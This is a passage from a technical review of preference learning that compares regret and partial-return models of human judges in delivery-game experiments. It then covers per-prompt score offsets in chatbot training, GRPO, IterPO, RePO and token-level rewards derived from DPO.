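Regret describes these judges clearly better than partial return does, but not precisely. Its loss of 0.573 means it gave the recorded answers a typical probability of 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. Neither could have got near 100%, partly because every "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.693 under any of these models.

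The fitted weights show that people gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to the reward it collected, but only about half as much weight to its starting position as the regret model does. The corridor segments Idle and Detour have equal regret, while the bootstrapped-return model puts Detour ahead by 1. The fitted weights put Detour ahead by 0.41, so these people were roughly halfway between the two models.

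Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time. Adding a chance of random answers did not improve any of the fits here, perhaps because Knox and colleagues had already removed the least attentive workers.

### Learning to drive from the answers

Learning a reward under the regret model requires the optimal values for every candidate reward, and solving the whole game each time would be slow. Knox and colleagues instead used *successor features*, which measure how much of each kind of reward a policy will collect.

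Suppose that, from some cell, one policy crosses four white cells before arriving and another crosses two brick cells. If white costs 1, brick costs 3 and arriving earns 50, the policies are worth 46 and 44. If white costs 3 and brick costs 1, they are worth 38 and 48. The counts stay the same when the prices change, so the learner can revalue a policy with a single multiplication. It then takes the best of the stored policies as its estimate of the optimal value:

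$$V^*_w(s) \approx \max_{\pi}\ \psi^\pi(s)\cdot w,$$

where $\psi^\pi(s)$ holds the counts for policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $w$ holds the prices. The learner estimates $Q^*$ in the same way and subtracts to get the regret. (It actually uses a smooth version of the maximum, so that it can adjust $w$ gradually.)

The estimate can be too low, because the best policy may not be among those stored. Knox and colleagues stored policies that were optimal for 70 randomly drawn rewards, and left out any that were also optimal for the true reward, since a developer would not have those either. The method took longer to run than the partial-return method. Its loss also kept spiking during training, so they kept the reward with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

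To see how many answers each method needs, the researchers divided the 1,812 answers into smaller sets and used each method to learn a separate reward from each set. They computed the best policy for each reward and measured its true return on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1. With about 180 answers or more, both methods always scored above 0.9. With sets of 18 to 90 answers, the regret method scored above 0.9 more often than the other method.

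Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same prices, and found no significant difference between the methods for any number of answers. The evidence that the regret method needs fewer answers therefore comes from only one map, the one on which people gave their answers.

The choice of pairs made the largest difference. Without the pairs in which one clip ended early, the partial-return method scored $-12.7$, far worse than random driving, while the regret method scored 0.999. This is the same problem that the undetectable constant caused in the gridworld simulations, but with human answers.

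Since these people answered more by regret than by partial return, the partial-return method is also a rough example, from human data, of using an advantage as a reward. It worked well with a few hundred answers when they included pairs that could be used to determine the constant, and failed without such pairs, as expected from the simulations. The example is rough because the learner had only six weights, one for each kind of reward, while a true advantage function needs different values for the same move in different places.

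### Showing, teaching and asking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether researchers could make people's answers fit a chosen model. They tried three interventions on the delivery game:

- **Showing the quantity.** Beside each clip, people saw either its score (the partial return) or its "opportunity cost" (the regret). Nobody told them to use it.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised using it with feedback.
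- **Changing the question.** The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" One group was asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" and another which reflected "better decision-making".

The researchers also repeated the training experiment with a new game for the comparisons, in which a spaceship flies to Earth and the prices are different. The table gives the share of answers that the targeted model predicts correctly if it always picks the clip with the better score. Because judges could also answer "same", choosing between the two clips at random would not be right 50% of the time.

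| Intervention | People per group | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | 39–42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Showing | 42–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | No |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
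| Training, then a new game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect, but a developer couldn't do this in practice, because calculating it requires the reward they are trying to learn. The groups also judged different mixes of pairs. One clip ended early in 46% of the pairs judged by the group that saw scores, compared with 21% of those judged by the control group. Since the partial-return learner needs such pairs, some of the improvement in its learned reward may have come from this difference.

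Training also worked, although this is less surprising because, in the final question, people trained on partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far". They were doing a sum as much as expressing a preference. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they answered 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret.

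In the new game, training on regret had no effect on the fit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since this group found it harder to concentrate and was less confident about calculating regret. The control group was already at 72.9%, which also left less room for improvement.

The easiest intervention is to change only the question. Asking about immediate outcomes raised the fit to partial return by about 10 percentage points, which was statistically significant. The fit to regret did not change significantly when the question was about decision-making. The researchers chose the wording by vote, so other questions might work better.

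The significance tests assume that each answer is independent, even though most groups had only nine or ten people who gave about 50 answers each. One person with unusual habits can supply about a tenth of a group's data. The large effects of showing and training would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the effect of the question is less certain.

### When better-fitting answers teach a worse reward

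People trained on partial return gave answers that matched the partial-return model well, but the reward learned from those answers often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had generated the clips mostly with random moves, and few pairs contained a clip that ended early. To test whether this explained the poor driving, they added 50 suitable pairs, answered by a program. The learned rewards then led to near-optimal driving more often.

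The same learner did better with answers from people trained on regret, even though it still assumed partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something like an optimal advantage function, which worked as a reward, but they leave this question to future work. The learner again had only one weight for each kind of reward. If the suggestion is right, a developer who models the judge wrongly but collects advantage-like answers could do better than one who models the judge correctly but collects answers about reward.

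### Decisions or outcomes?

None of these experiments involved chance, so regret was the same as the change in expected return, which differs from regret only in counting luck. To separate the two measures, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the van to a random tunnel exit. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but either decision can turn out well or badly.

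With the neutral question, change in expected return predicted 67.8% of the answers and regret predicted 65.9%, which is too close to say which model people follow. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return, but it raised that model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, which was not significant. Measured by loss, the question significantly improved the fit to regret, an unintended effect. Asking about decision-making lowered regret's accuracy to 61.2%.

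These results come from ten people per group and one map. They don't show whether people would prefer a foolish gamble that succeeded to a sensible choice that failed, which is the most important case for telling the two models apart.

### What people do when nobody steers them

The control groups provide a second test of the 2022 finding. Regret predicted more of their answers than partial return did in all four experiments without tunnels, by 7 points in the first and by 13 to 15 in the others.

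The most convincing evidence for regret comes from the control group in the training experiment, because its instructions explained the "score so far" and never mentioned regret. Any influence from the instructions should have favoured partial return, but the figure for regret was still higher (68.8% against 53.7%). The control group in the first experiment is less convincing because its practice games displayed the opportunity cost.

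Results from these groups cannot show whether regret is a better model than bootstrapped return. In the training and question experiments, both clips in a pair started in the same place, so the starting value cancelled and regret made exactly the same predictions as bootstrapped return with correct optimal values. The 2022 study used clips with different starting places, and its fitted weights fall between the two models. Knox and colleagues also used a version of bootstrapped return with correct optimal values to learn rewards from the 2022 answers. The regret method did as well or better at every number of answers tested.

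That does not test the full bootstrapped-return model, because Marklund and Van Roy allow the judge's estimate of the future to be wrong. A test would need people with known false beliefs about the game, such as workers whose instructions said that a locked door was open. Marklund and Van Roy's own simulation used programs as judges.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell, Booth and Stone also worked on both human studies. A brief literature search found no independent test of these models on human answers, but it was too limited to show that none exists. The evidence favours regret over partial return fairly consistently, but it comes from one research group and mostly from one game.

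### Choosing what to ask for

If instructions can change what people report, a developer can partly choose whether to collect judgements of reward or of decisions. Knox and colleagues simulated both options on 100 random delivery maps, using a partial-return method for judgements of reward and a regret method for judgements of decisions. Each method learned from answers generated by a program that followed that method's own model of how people compare behaviours. With 30 answers, there were 17 maps where only the regret method produced near-optimal driving and 7 where only the partial-return method did. When some cells held a gamble that won 1,000 or lost 50, the regret method succeeded on all ten maps tested and the partial-return method on none.

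This favours asking about decisions, provided that people can judge them. But Knox and colleagues also tested each learner on answers generated by the other model, and assuming partial return when the answers followed regret did less harm than assuming regret when they followed partial return. A developer who asks people to judge decisions, but gets judgements of reward, could therefore be worse off for using the regret method.

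In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting people's judgements of both outcomes and decisions. People could then say that winning the lottery is better than losing, and also that buying the ticket was a mistake. The developer would have to keep the two sets of judgements separate, because they would contradict each other if a learner treated them as one.

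### From three moves to a long reply

The researchers in these studies taught participants the true reward. This let the researchers check the learned rewards, but in most real uses people judge by goals they have never written down. The clips were also only three moves long, and participants could see the whole map. Someone watching a robot assemble an engine might not know which move was best, and might judge by visible results instead.

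There is little direct evidence about long written replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Other studies found that people interpret instructions such as "choose the more helpful reply" in different ways. These findings suggest that the wording of the instructions matters for text too, but they don't show whether readers add up the merits of each sentence or judge how well the writer chose it. To repeat the delivery study with text, researchers would need to know the reward for each sentence and the value of every unfinished draft.

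## Language-model training that treats each reply as a one-step decision

The workers in the delivery study compared clips that started in different places and sometimes ended the episode. By contrast, a person who rates chatbot replies usually compares two replies to the same prompt, which may be a question or the whole conversation so far. Some developers collect a ranking of several replies and split it into pairs, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. A ranking of four replies gives six pairs, all with the same prompt.

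The developer uses the logistic rule to fit a score $g(x,y)$ for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, keeps the model close to that copy. Without it, the model can drift toward odd replies that the fitted score overrates. In early large systems the algorithm was usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still counts as an important baseline.

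The objective is a contextual bandit problem because it concerns only one prompt and one reply. Even if the prompt is the user's third message in a conversation, the objective doesn't depend on the user's fourth.

### An offset for every prompt

Suppose two scoring functions $g$ and $g'$ predict the same odds for every pair of replies to every prompt. Then for any two replies to a prompt $x$,

$$g'(x,y_1) - g'(x,y_2) = g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2), \quad\text{so}\quad g'(x,y_1) - g(x,y_1) = g'(x,y_2) - g(x,y_2).$$

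The functions $g$ and $g'$ differ by the same amount for every reply to a given prompt, so $g'(x,y) = g(x,y) + b(x)$. Conversely, any such $b(x)$ cancels when a judge compares two replies to $x$. Unlimited comparisons from a logistic judge with a known temperature therefore determine the scores up to a separate offset for each prompt.

The corridor had only one undetectable constant because its judge also compared steps from different states. Here, judges compare only replies to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant, and a developer with 10,000 prompts has 10,000 of them. The fitted network still outputs a definite number for each reply, but the general level of those numbers for a given prompt depends on the network's starting weights and how it generalises, not on the judges' comparisons.

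In one-step training this does no harm. Replacing $g$ with $g + b$ changes the objective to

$$J_{g+b}(\pi) = J_g(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[b(x)].$$

The added term is the same for every model, so the ranking of models stays the same, with or without the KL penalty. The best model under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{g(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An offset multiplies the top and the bottom by $e^{b(x)/\beta}$ and disappears. If the frozen copy gives two replies equal probability and $\beta = 1$, scores of 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 101 and 100.

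The argument holds only if $\rho$ does not depend on the model. If a reply changes which prompt comes next, the average of $b(x)$ depends on the model's behaviour and no longer drops out.

### Scores for different prompts

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) derives the same ambiguity and warns against directly comparing scores across prompts. Suppose a developer keeps only replies that score above 2 as examples for further training. One prompt has replies scoring 3 and 2.5, and another has replies scoring 1 and $-4$. The filter keeps both replies to the first prompt and neither reply to the second. Subtracting 3 from the first pair and adding 3 to the second would fit the judges' answers equally well, but the filter would then keep only the reply that now scores 4. Two models' average scores on the same prompts are still comparable because the offsets cancel, but they need not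 cancel when one model's average on medical questions is compared with its average on legal questions.

PPO makes a related comparison during training by subtracting a learned estimate of the prompt's average score from each sampled reply's score. If this estimate starts at zero and the prompt has an offset of 5, replies with scores of 6 and 5 are both far above the estimate, and PPO makes whichever one it sampled more likely. These updates roughly balance over many samples, but they add noise early in training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* proves that PPO's updates change with the offsets if the initial estimate stays the same. The updates of its own method, P3O, do not depend on the offsets because P3O uses only score differences between replies to the same prompt.

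Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO, samples several replies to a prompt and subtracts their mean score. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, interpret this as a way of fixing the offset. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's scores, which has a side effect if there is a KL penalty. Maximising $g/\sigma - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same as maximising $g - \beta\sigma D_{\text{KL}}$, so the penalty becomes stronger on prompts whose replies vary more in quality. (Kim and colleagues have the weight divided by $\sigma$ instead of multiplied, which seems to be a slip.)

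Another convention they describe gives the reply "I don't know" a score of zero on every prompt and scores correct answers above zero and wrong answers below. This is the economists' anchor action, and it has the same weakness here. Declining to answer is worse when the question is easy than when it is impossible, so setting both to zero makes every reply to the easy question look better than it should, relative to replies to the impossible one.

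Judges could also compare replies to different prompts. A judge who follows the regret model would be indifferent between the best replies to any two prompts, so these comparisons would reduce the 10,000 offsets to one. But probably few people could judge reliably whether a good limerick is a better decision than good tax advice.

### A conversation with two turns

The offsets start to matter when a developer adds scores over a conversation. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. The chatbot can guess what the user meant and answer at once, which earns 0.6 on average and ends the conversation. Or it can ask a clarifying question, which earns 0 and leads to a second turn, where a good answer earns 1 and a bad one 0. Without discounting, the best plan is to ask and then answer well.

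The table lists four signals a developer might have and the chatbot's first reply when it uses each signal greedily or sums it over the conversation.

| Signal | Answer at once | Ask | Second turn, good answer | Second turn, bad answer | Greedy first reply | Summed first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Answer | Ask |
| Optimal advantage | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Ask | Ask |
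| Optimal advantage, offset of −0.5 on second turn | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Ask | Answer |
| Policy advantage | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | Answer | Ask |

If the score used in one-step training is a reward, training selects the reply with the highest immediate reward, which gives 0.6 instead of 1. Selecting the reply with the highest optimal advantage gives 1, because the optimal advantage includes the value of the second turn.

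The third row has an offset $b$ on the second turn. Asking and then answering well now totals $b$, while answering at once totals $-0.4$. A chatbot that maximises the sum answers at once whenever $b$ is below $-0.4$. The judges cannot reveal this, because both second-turn replies contain the same offset. Greedy use is unaffected. (An offset on the first turn is harmless even in the sum, since every conversation passes through that turn once.)

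Positive offsets cause the opposite mistake, making the chatbot ask pointless questions. If answering at once earned 1.2, asking would have an advantage of $-0.2$, but an offset above 0.2 on the second turn would make the chatbot ask anyway.

Subtracting the group's mean, as GRPO does, removes the unknown offset but does not make the scores safe to add across turns. In the case where answering at once earns 1.2, the current model might always answer at once but answer badly if it reached the second turn. The mean on that turn is then the score of a bad answer, so a good answer scores $+1$ after the subtraction. Asking and then answering well totals $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$, against 0 for answering at once, so the sum rewards the chatbot for reaching a turn that it currently handles badly.

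The last row of the table gives the advantage of a policy that answers at once and would answer badly on the second turn. Under this policy, asking leads to a return of 0, so the advantage of asking is $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$. Choosing each reply greedily by this advantage therefore keeps the wrong first reply but corrects the second. Summing the advantages over both turns gives $-0.6 + 1 = 0.4$ for asking and then answering well, which beats the 0 for answering at once. As with the optimal advantage, an offset below $-0.4$ on the second turn would reverse this ranking.

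Some developers have started to collect labels that take later turns into account. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), simulated users reply to each clarifying question, and the language model then gives a final answer. The preference between asking and answering directly depends on which led to the answer the user expected. These labels depend on how a particular model uses the clarification, so they resemble comparisons of advantages under that model's policy. If the model wasted the clarification, the labels would favour answering at once.

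### The regret reading of chatbot training

Knox and colleagues use the difference between the first two rows to reinterpret RLHF. The developers of ChatGPT and Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from DeepMind, trained models for multi-turn conversations but treated each reply as a one-step decision. If the fitted score is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, a choice that Knox and colleagues call unexplained. Under partial return, comparisons of single replies contain no information about the discount factor, so they cannot justify this choice.

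If the judges' preferences follow the regret model, the fitted score is an optimal advantage. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is then the best policy for the whole conversation, whatever the discount factor. Developers who thought they were fitting a reward would have been fitting an advantage and using it correctly, by maximizing it greedily.

This reading makes the theory of chatbot training more consistent but does not change the training. A developer who interprets the learned function as a reward and one who interprets it as an advantage would fit the same function to the same answers and get the same chatbot, so we cannot tell from the success of such chatbots which interpretation is right.

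For many prompts the question does not even arise. When a reply ends the episode, as a summary or the solution to a maths problem does, its $Q^*$ is just its reward. Its optimal advantage is

$$A^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \max_{y'} r(x,y'),$$

which is the reward plus an offset for the prompt. One-step training ignores such offsets, so the two readings differ only when the conversation continues.

For language models, the argument depends on how annotators judge replies, and there is little evidence about that. In a talk about this work, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox calls the claim that annotators give regret-based preferences "our hypothesis". The supporting experiments used three-move clips of a delivery van, not chatbot replies.

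The two-turn example could be used to test which model judges follow. A logistic judge who follows partial return would prefer answering at once 65% of the time, while one who follows the regret model would prefer asking for clarification 60% of the time. But a preference for answering at once would not prove that a judge ignores the future, because a judge who expects the chatbot to waste the clarification would also prefer answering at once 65% of the time. To distinguish these two judges, researchers would have to know what each expects to happen next, as well as how much they value each outcome.

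The KL penalty complicates the regret reading too. The optimal advantage is calculated for a perfect second turn, but the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy may keep the model from answering that well. Suppose the copy answers the second turn well half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model answers well 73% of the time, so asking is worth 0.73, more than the 0.6 for answering at once. With a stronger penalty of $\beta = 4$, it answers well only 56% of the time, so asking is worth less than answering at once, but the optimal advantage is still 0.4 higher for asking.

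The choice between the partial-return and regret interpretations affects training when judges compare conversations that contain more than one reply. Suppose two conversations both open with the clarifying question, and one ends with a good answer and the other with a bad one. If a developer assumes partial return and a discount factor of zero, only the first reply counts, so the model predicts that the judge is equally likely to prefer either conversation. The regret model predicts that the judge prefers the one with the good answer 73% of the time. Knox gives this difference as a practical reason to care about the interpretation.

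It also matters to a developer who wants an actual reward to use over long conversations, perhaps because users' behaviour will change. The regret model offers a way to learn one, but it requires repeatedly re-estimating optimal values, which Knox and colleagues describe as a research challenge for tasks as complex as dialogue.

### Scoring a reply by how the conversation turns out

A developer who can observe outcomes doesn't need to rely on annotators to foresee them. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, keep the one-step training and replace the score with the current model's $Q$-function. Their method, IterPO, repeats four steps:

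1. Deploy the current model $\pi$ and record whole conversations.
2. For each reply, add up the discounted rewards that followed it.
3. Fit a function to these totals, which estimates $Q^\pi(x,y)$.
4. Train the model with GRPO on single replies, using this function as the score, and deploy the result.

This procedure uses no comparisons, so the fitted function has no undetectable offset. GRPO still subtracts the mean score of the replies to each prompt, and the mean of $Q^\pi$ over the model's own replies is roughly $V^\pi$. IterPO therefore comes close to using a policy advantage greedily, which chose the wrong first reply in the two-turn example. Repeating the procedure solves this because the model answers the second turn well after the first round, so in the next round asking has a $Q$-value of 1, which exceeds 0.6.

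That assumes the records contain some second turns. A chatbot that always answers immediately produces none, so the fitted function would have to extrapolate the value of asking a question. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the model to vary its tone, length and style during data collection. The recorded outcomes would then come from a different policy, so estimating $Q^\pi$ would need a correction that the simple version of IterPO lacks.

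They prove that each round improves the model if the new replies have at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ as the old ones after every possible history. The proof adds up the old model's advantages over the conversations that the new model $\pi'$ has. The discounted total equals the improvement in value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,y_t)\Big] = V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0).$$

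If the average advantage of the new replies is at least zero in every state, the improvement is also at least zero. With estimation errors of up to $\epsilon$ in the $Q$-function, and no KL penalty or other errors, the guarantee weakens to a loss of at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At the discount factor of 0.9 that Jiang and colleagues used, an error of 0.02 allows a loss of 0.4, which is larger than any of the improvements in their main results. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the method to work, but confirming that it does requires experiments.

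They tested IterPO on six negotiation games, including haggling over an item for sale (Craigslist) and dividing up books, hats and balls (Deal or No Deal) or camping supplies (CaSiNo). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, played both sides, but only one side was trained. Each of the four rounds used 400 conversations, and the only reward came at the end of each conversation, for the quality of the deal.

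The most relevant comparison is with an otherwise identical version with a discount factor of zero. The table shows the average discounted return in new scenarios, using the best of the four rounds for each method. The last column shows the result for the best of the five other trained methods in each game.

| Game | Before training | Discount factor 0 | IterPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
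| Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| CaSiNo | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Averaged over the games, the one-step version achieved about 60% of IterPO's improvement. A reply earns an immediate reward if the other side accepts the deal in its next message, so a model that considers only immediate rewards can still learn which offers close a deal. Accounting for later turns added almost nothing in Craigslist, where price is the only issue. It helped more in games with several issues, where a player can gain by finding out what the other side wants. In Deal or No Deal, four rounds of IterPO increased how often the model used information from its partner, from 83% to 91% of conversations.

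Each method had only three training runs, and the standard errors are as large as 0.06. IterPO's advantage over the one-step version is clearest in Alliance, a negotiation over five project issues, but it depends on choosing the best round. After the fourth round, IterPO's return in Alliance had dropped to 0.51, below the one-step version's 0.55. In Deal or No Deal, the one-step version dropped to 0.36, while IterPO stayed at 0.70.

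With a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, IterPO beat the one-step version in five of six games, including Alliance, where it scored 0.83 to the one-step version's 0.43. It barely learned CaSiNo, where its return rose from 0.02 to 0.06, because the untrained model hardly ever reached a deal and so had almost no rewards to learn from.

These experiments show that long-run values can improve one-step training when outcomes are measurable. They don't test the regret reading, since nobody compared replies, and a fixed language model simulated the customers and negotiating partners.

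### Building regret into the score

Kim and colleagues return to comparisons and put regret into the preference model itself. Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate score and fits the language model straight to the comparisons, using $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the score of a reply. Their method, RePO, adapts the policy-labelled approach of Cho and colleagues from robot arms to text. It scores each step $y_t$ of a reply, given the text $s_t$ before it, by

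$$Q^\mu(s_t,y_t) - V^*(s_t) = \beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} - \bar D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*; s_t, y_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the model that wrote the reply, and $\bar D$ adds up how far $\mu$ departs from the optimal policy in the text that follows. The same promising opening therefore gets a lower score when $\mu$ is a weak model than when it is a strong one. Shaping the reward doesn't change this score, so the developer does not have to pick an offset. RePO estimates $\bar D$ in much the same way as the earlier method and has a variant for when $\mu$ is unknown.

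Cho and colleagues justified the approach partly by the danger of mistaking an agent's clumsiness for bad luck. Kim and colleagues point out that this reason does not apply to text, where the next state is just the old text plus the new words. They instead give a psychological reason, that people judge an unfinished piece of work by imagining how it will continue and what its author could have done differently. But RePO's experiments consider nothing after the end of the reply. A clarifying question gets no credit for the user's next message, so these experiments do not help solve the two-turn problem.

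For the first experiment, Kim and colleagues had four Qwen models each answer 16,000 prompts and used GPT-5-mini to grade the answers. They paired the best answer to each prompt with one of the others. For the second, they paired correct with incorrect solutions to maths problems. They trained two small models and compared RePO with DPO and several other methods, including KTO, which learns from replies labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. Arena-Hard uses another language model to judge answers to difficult prompts, and GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems.

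| Model and test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Arena-Hard | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO beats DPO in every row. Its results against KTO are mixed, although Kim and colleagues write that RePO consistently outperforms the existing methods on the preference tests. With the larger model, KTO did better on all five maths tests. When they repeated the evaluation with five random seeds, KTO's lead over RePO on GSM8K and MATH was about two to three percentage points, well outside the margin of error.

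The maths comparison also favours RePO because Kim and colleagues searched for good training settings only for RePO and its variant, and ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. This may explain some of the gain over DPO. They also tested the variant for unknown writers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it raised the MATH score from 42.2% to 46.5% but lowered the GSM8K score from 82.0% to 80.4%.

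None of the labels used to train RePO came from people. In the maths data, the preferred solution is the one with the right final answer. A judge following either partial return or the ordinary regret model would prefer it, because both solutions start from the same problem and are complete. RePO's results are therefore evidence about a training method, but provide little evidence about how annotators think.

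Kim and colleagues also cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) from correct solutions, removing the answer, and labelled the cut versions as worse than the originals. Adding these pairs raised the smaller model's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 77.7% with DPO, but left its score with RePO almost unchanged at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already treats unfinished solutions as worse, while DPO has to learn this from extra data. However, their main results give DPO 77.3% on the same test without the extra pairs. If that is the right baseline, the pairs added only about 0.4 percentage points.

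## Token-level rewards read off a trained language model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, the method that RePO builds on, and showed that the trained model's probabilities provide a score for every reply. Later researchers split this score into one number per token, a kind of advantage, and used these advantages as rewards for further training.

### The score inside the policy

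Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the best model under the KL penalty, and rearranging, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two of them. DPO therefore uses the first term, the scaled *log-ratio*, as the score in the logistic rule, and adjusts the model until the predicted choices match the judges' answers. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training raises one reply's probability from 2% to 6% and lowers another's from 4% to 1%. The log-ratios are 1.10 and $-1.39$, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first reply is 92%.

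Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, which is the per-prompt offset of one-step training. They prove that every equivalence class contains exactly one reward that is a log-ratio, if the reference model gives every reply nonzero probability. DPO can therefore represent any reward up to a per-prompt offset. Its offset subtracts the prompt's soft value, which makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1.

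In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. When the same models summarized news articles instead, the figures were 36% and 26%. These results measure the quality of the text the models write and don't show how well the log-ratio scores text by other writers.

### From replies to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so each token can count as an action. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and adding token $a$ leads with certainty to a longer text $s'$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, derived DPO again in this setting, where the soft values satisfy

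$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

There is no discounting, and $V$ is zero once the reply has ended. The best model's probabilities are $\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

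This is the soft advantage for a problem with a reference model. It is also the token's reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the soft value. Over a whole reply the values in between cancel:

$$\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0).$$

The left-hand side is the score that DPO gives the whole reply, and $V(s_0)$ is the prompt's value.

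Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime. The reply can be "Yes", or "No" followed by a proposed divisor, 7 or 9. The reward is 2 for the correct answer, "No" followed by 7, and 0 for the others. The reference model gives each of the two options a probability of 50% at each step, and $\beta = 1$. The soft values are 0.95 for the prompt and 1.43 after "No".

| Token | Reward | Probability in the best model | Log-ratio |
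|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 19% | −0.95 |
| No | 0 | 81% | 0.48 |
| 7, after "No" | 2 | 88% | 0.57 |
| 9, after "No" | 0 | 12% | −1.43 |

The token "No" has no reward of its own, but its log-ratio is positive because it makes a correct answer more likely. The correct reply's log-ratios sum to 1.05, which is 2 minus the prompt's value of 0.95. Each wrong reply's log-ratios sum to $-0.95$.

### What the exact optimum guarantees

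If a developer has the exact optimum $\pi^*$, its log-ratios are safe to use as token rewards. As with any soft advantage, $\pi^*$ is again the best policy for a second model trained on them with the same $\beta$ and reference model. Without a KL penalty, the second model would maximise the total reward minus a constant for each prompt, and would always answer "No, 7".

As in Contrastive Preference Learning, there is no undetectable constant. But the developer has to compute the log-ratios with the reference model used in training. The environment also has to stay the same, as the example of the blocked passage in the corridor showed.

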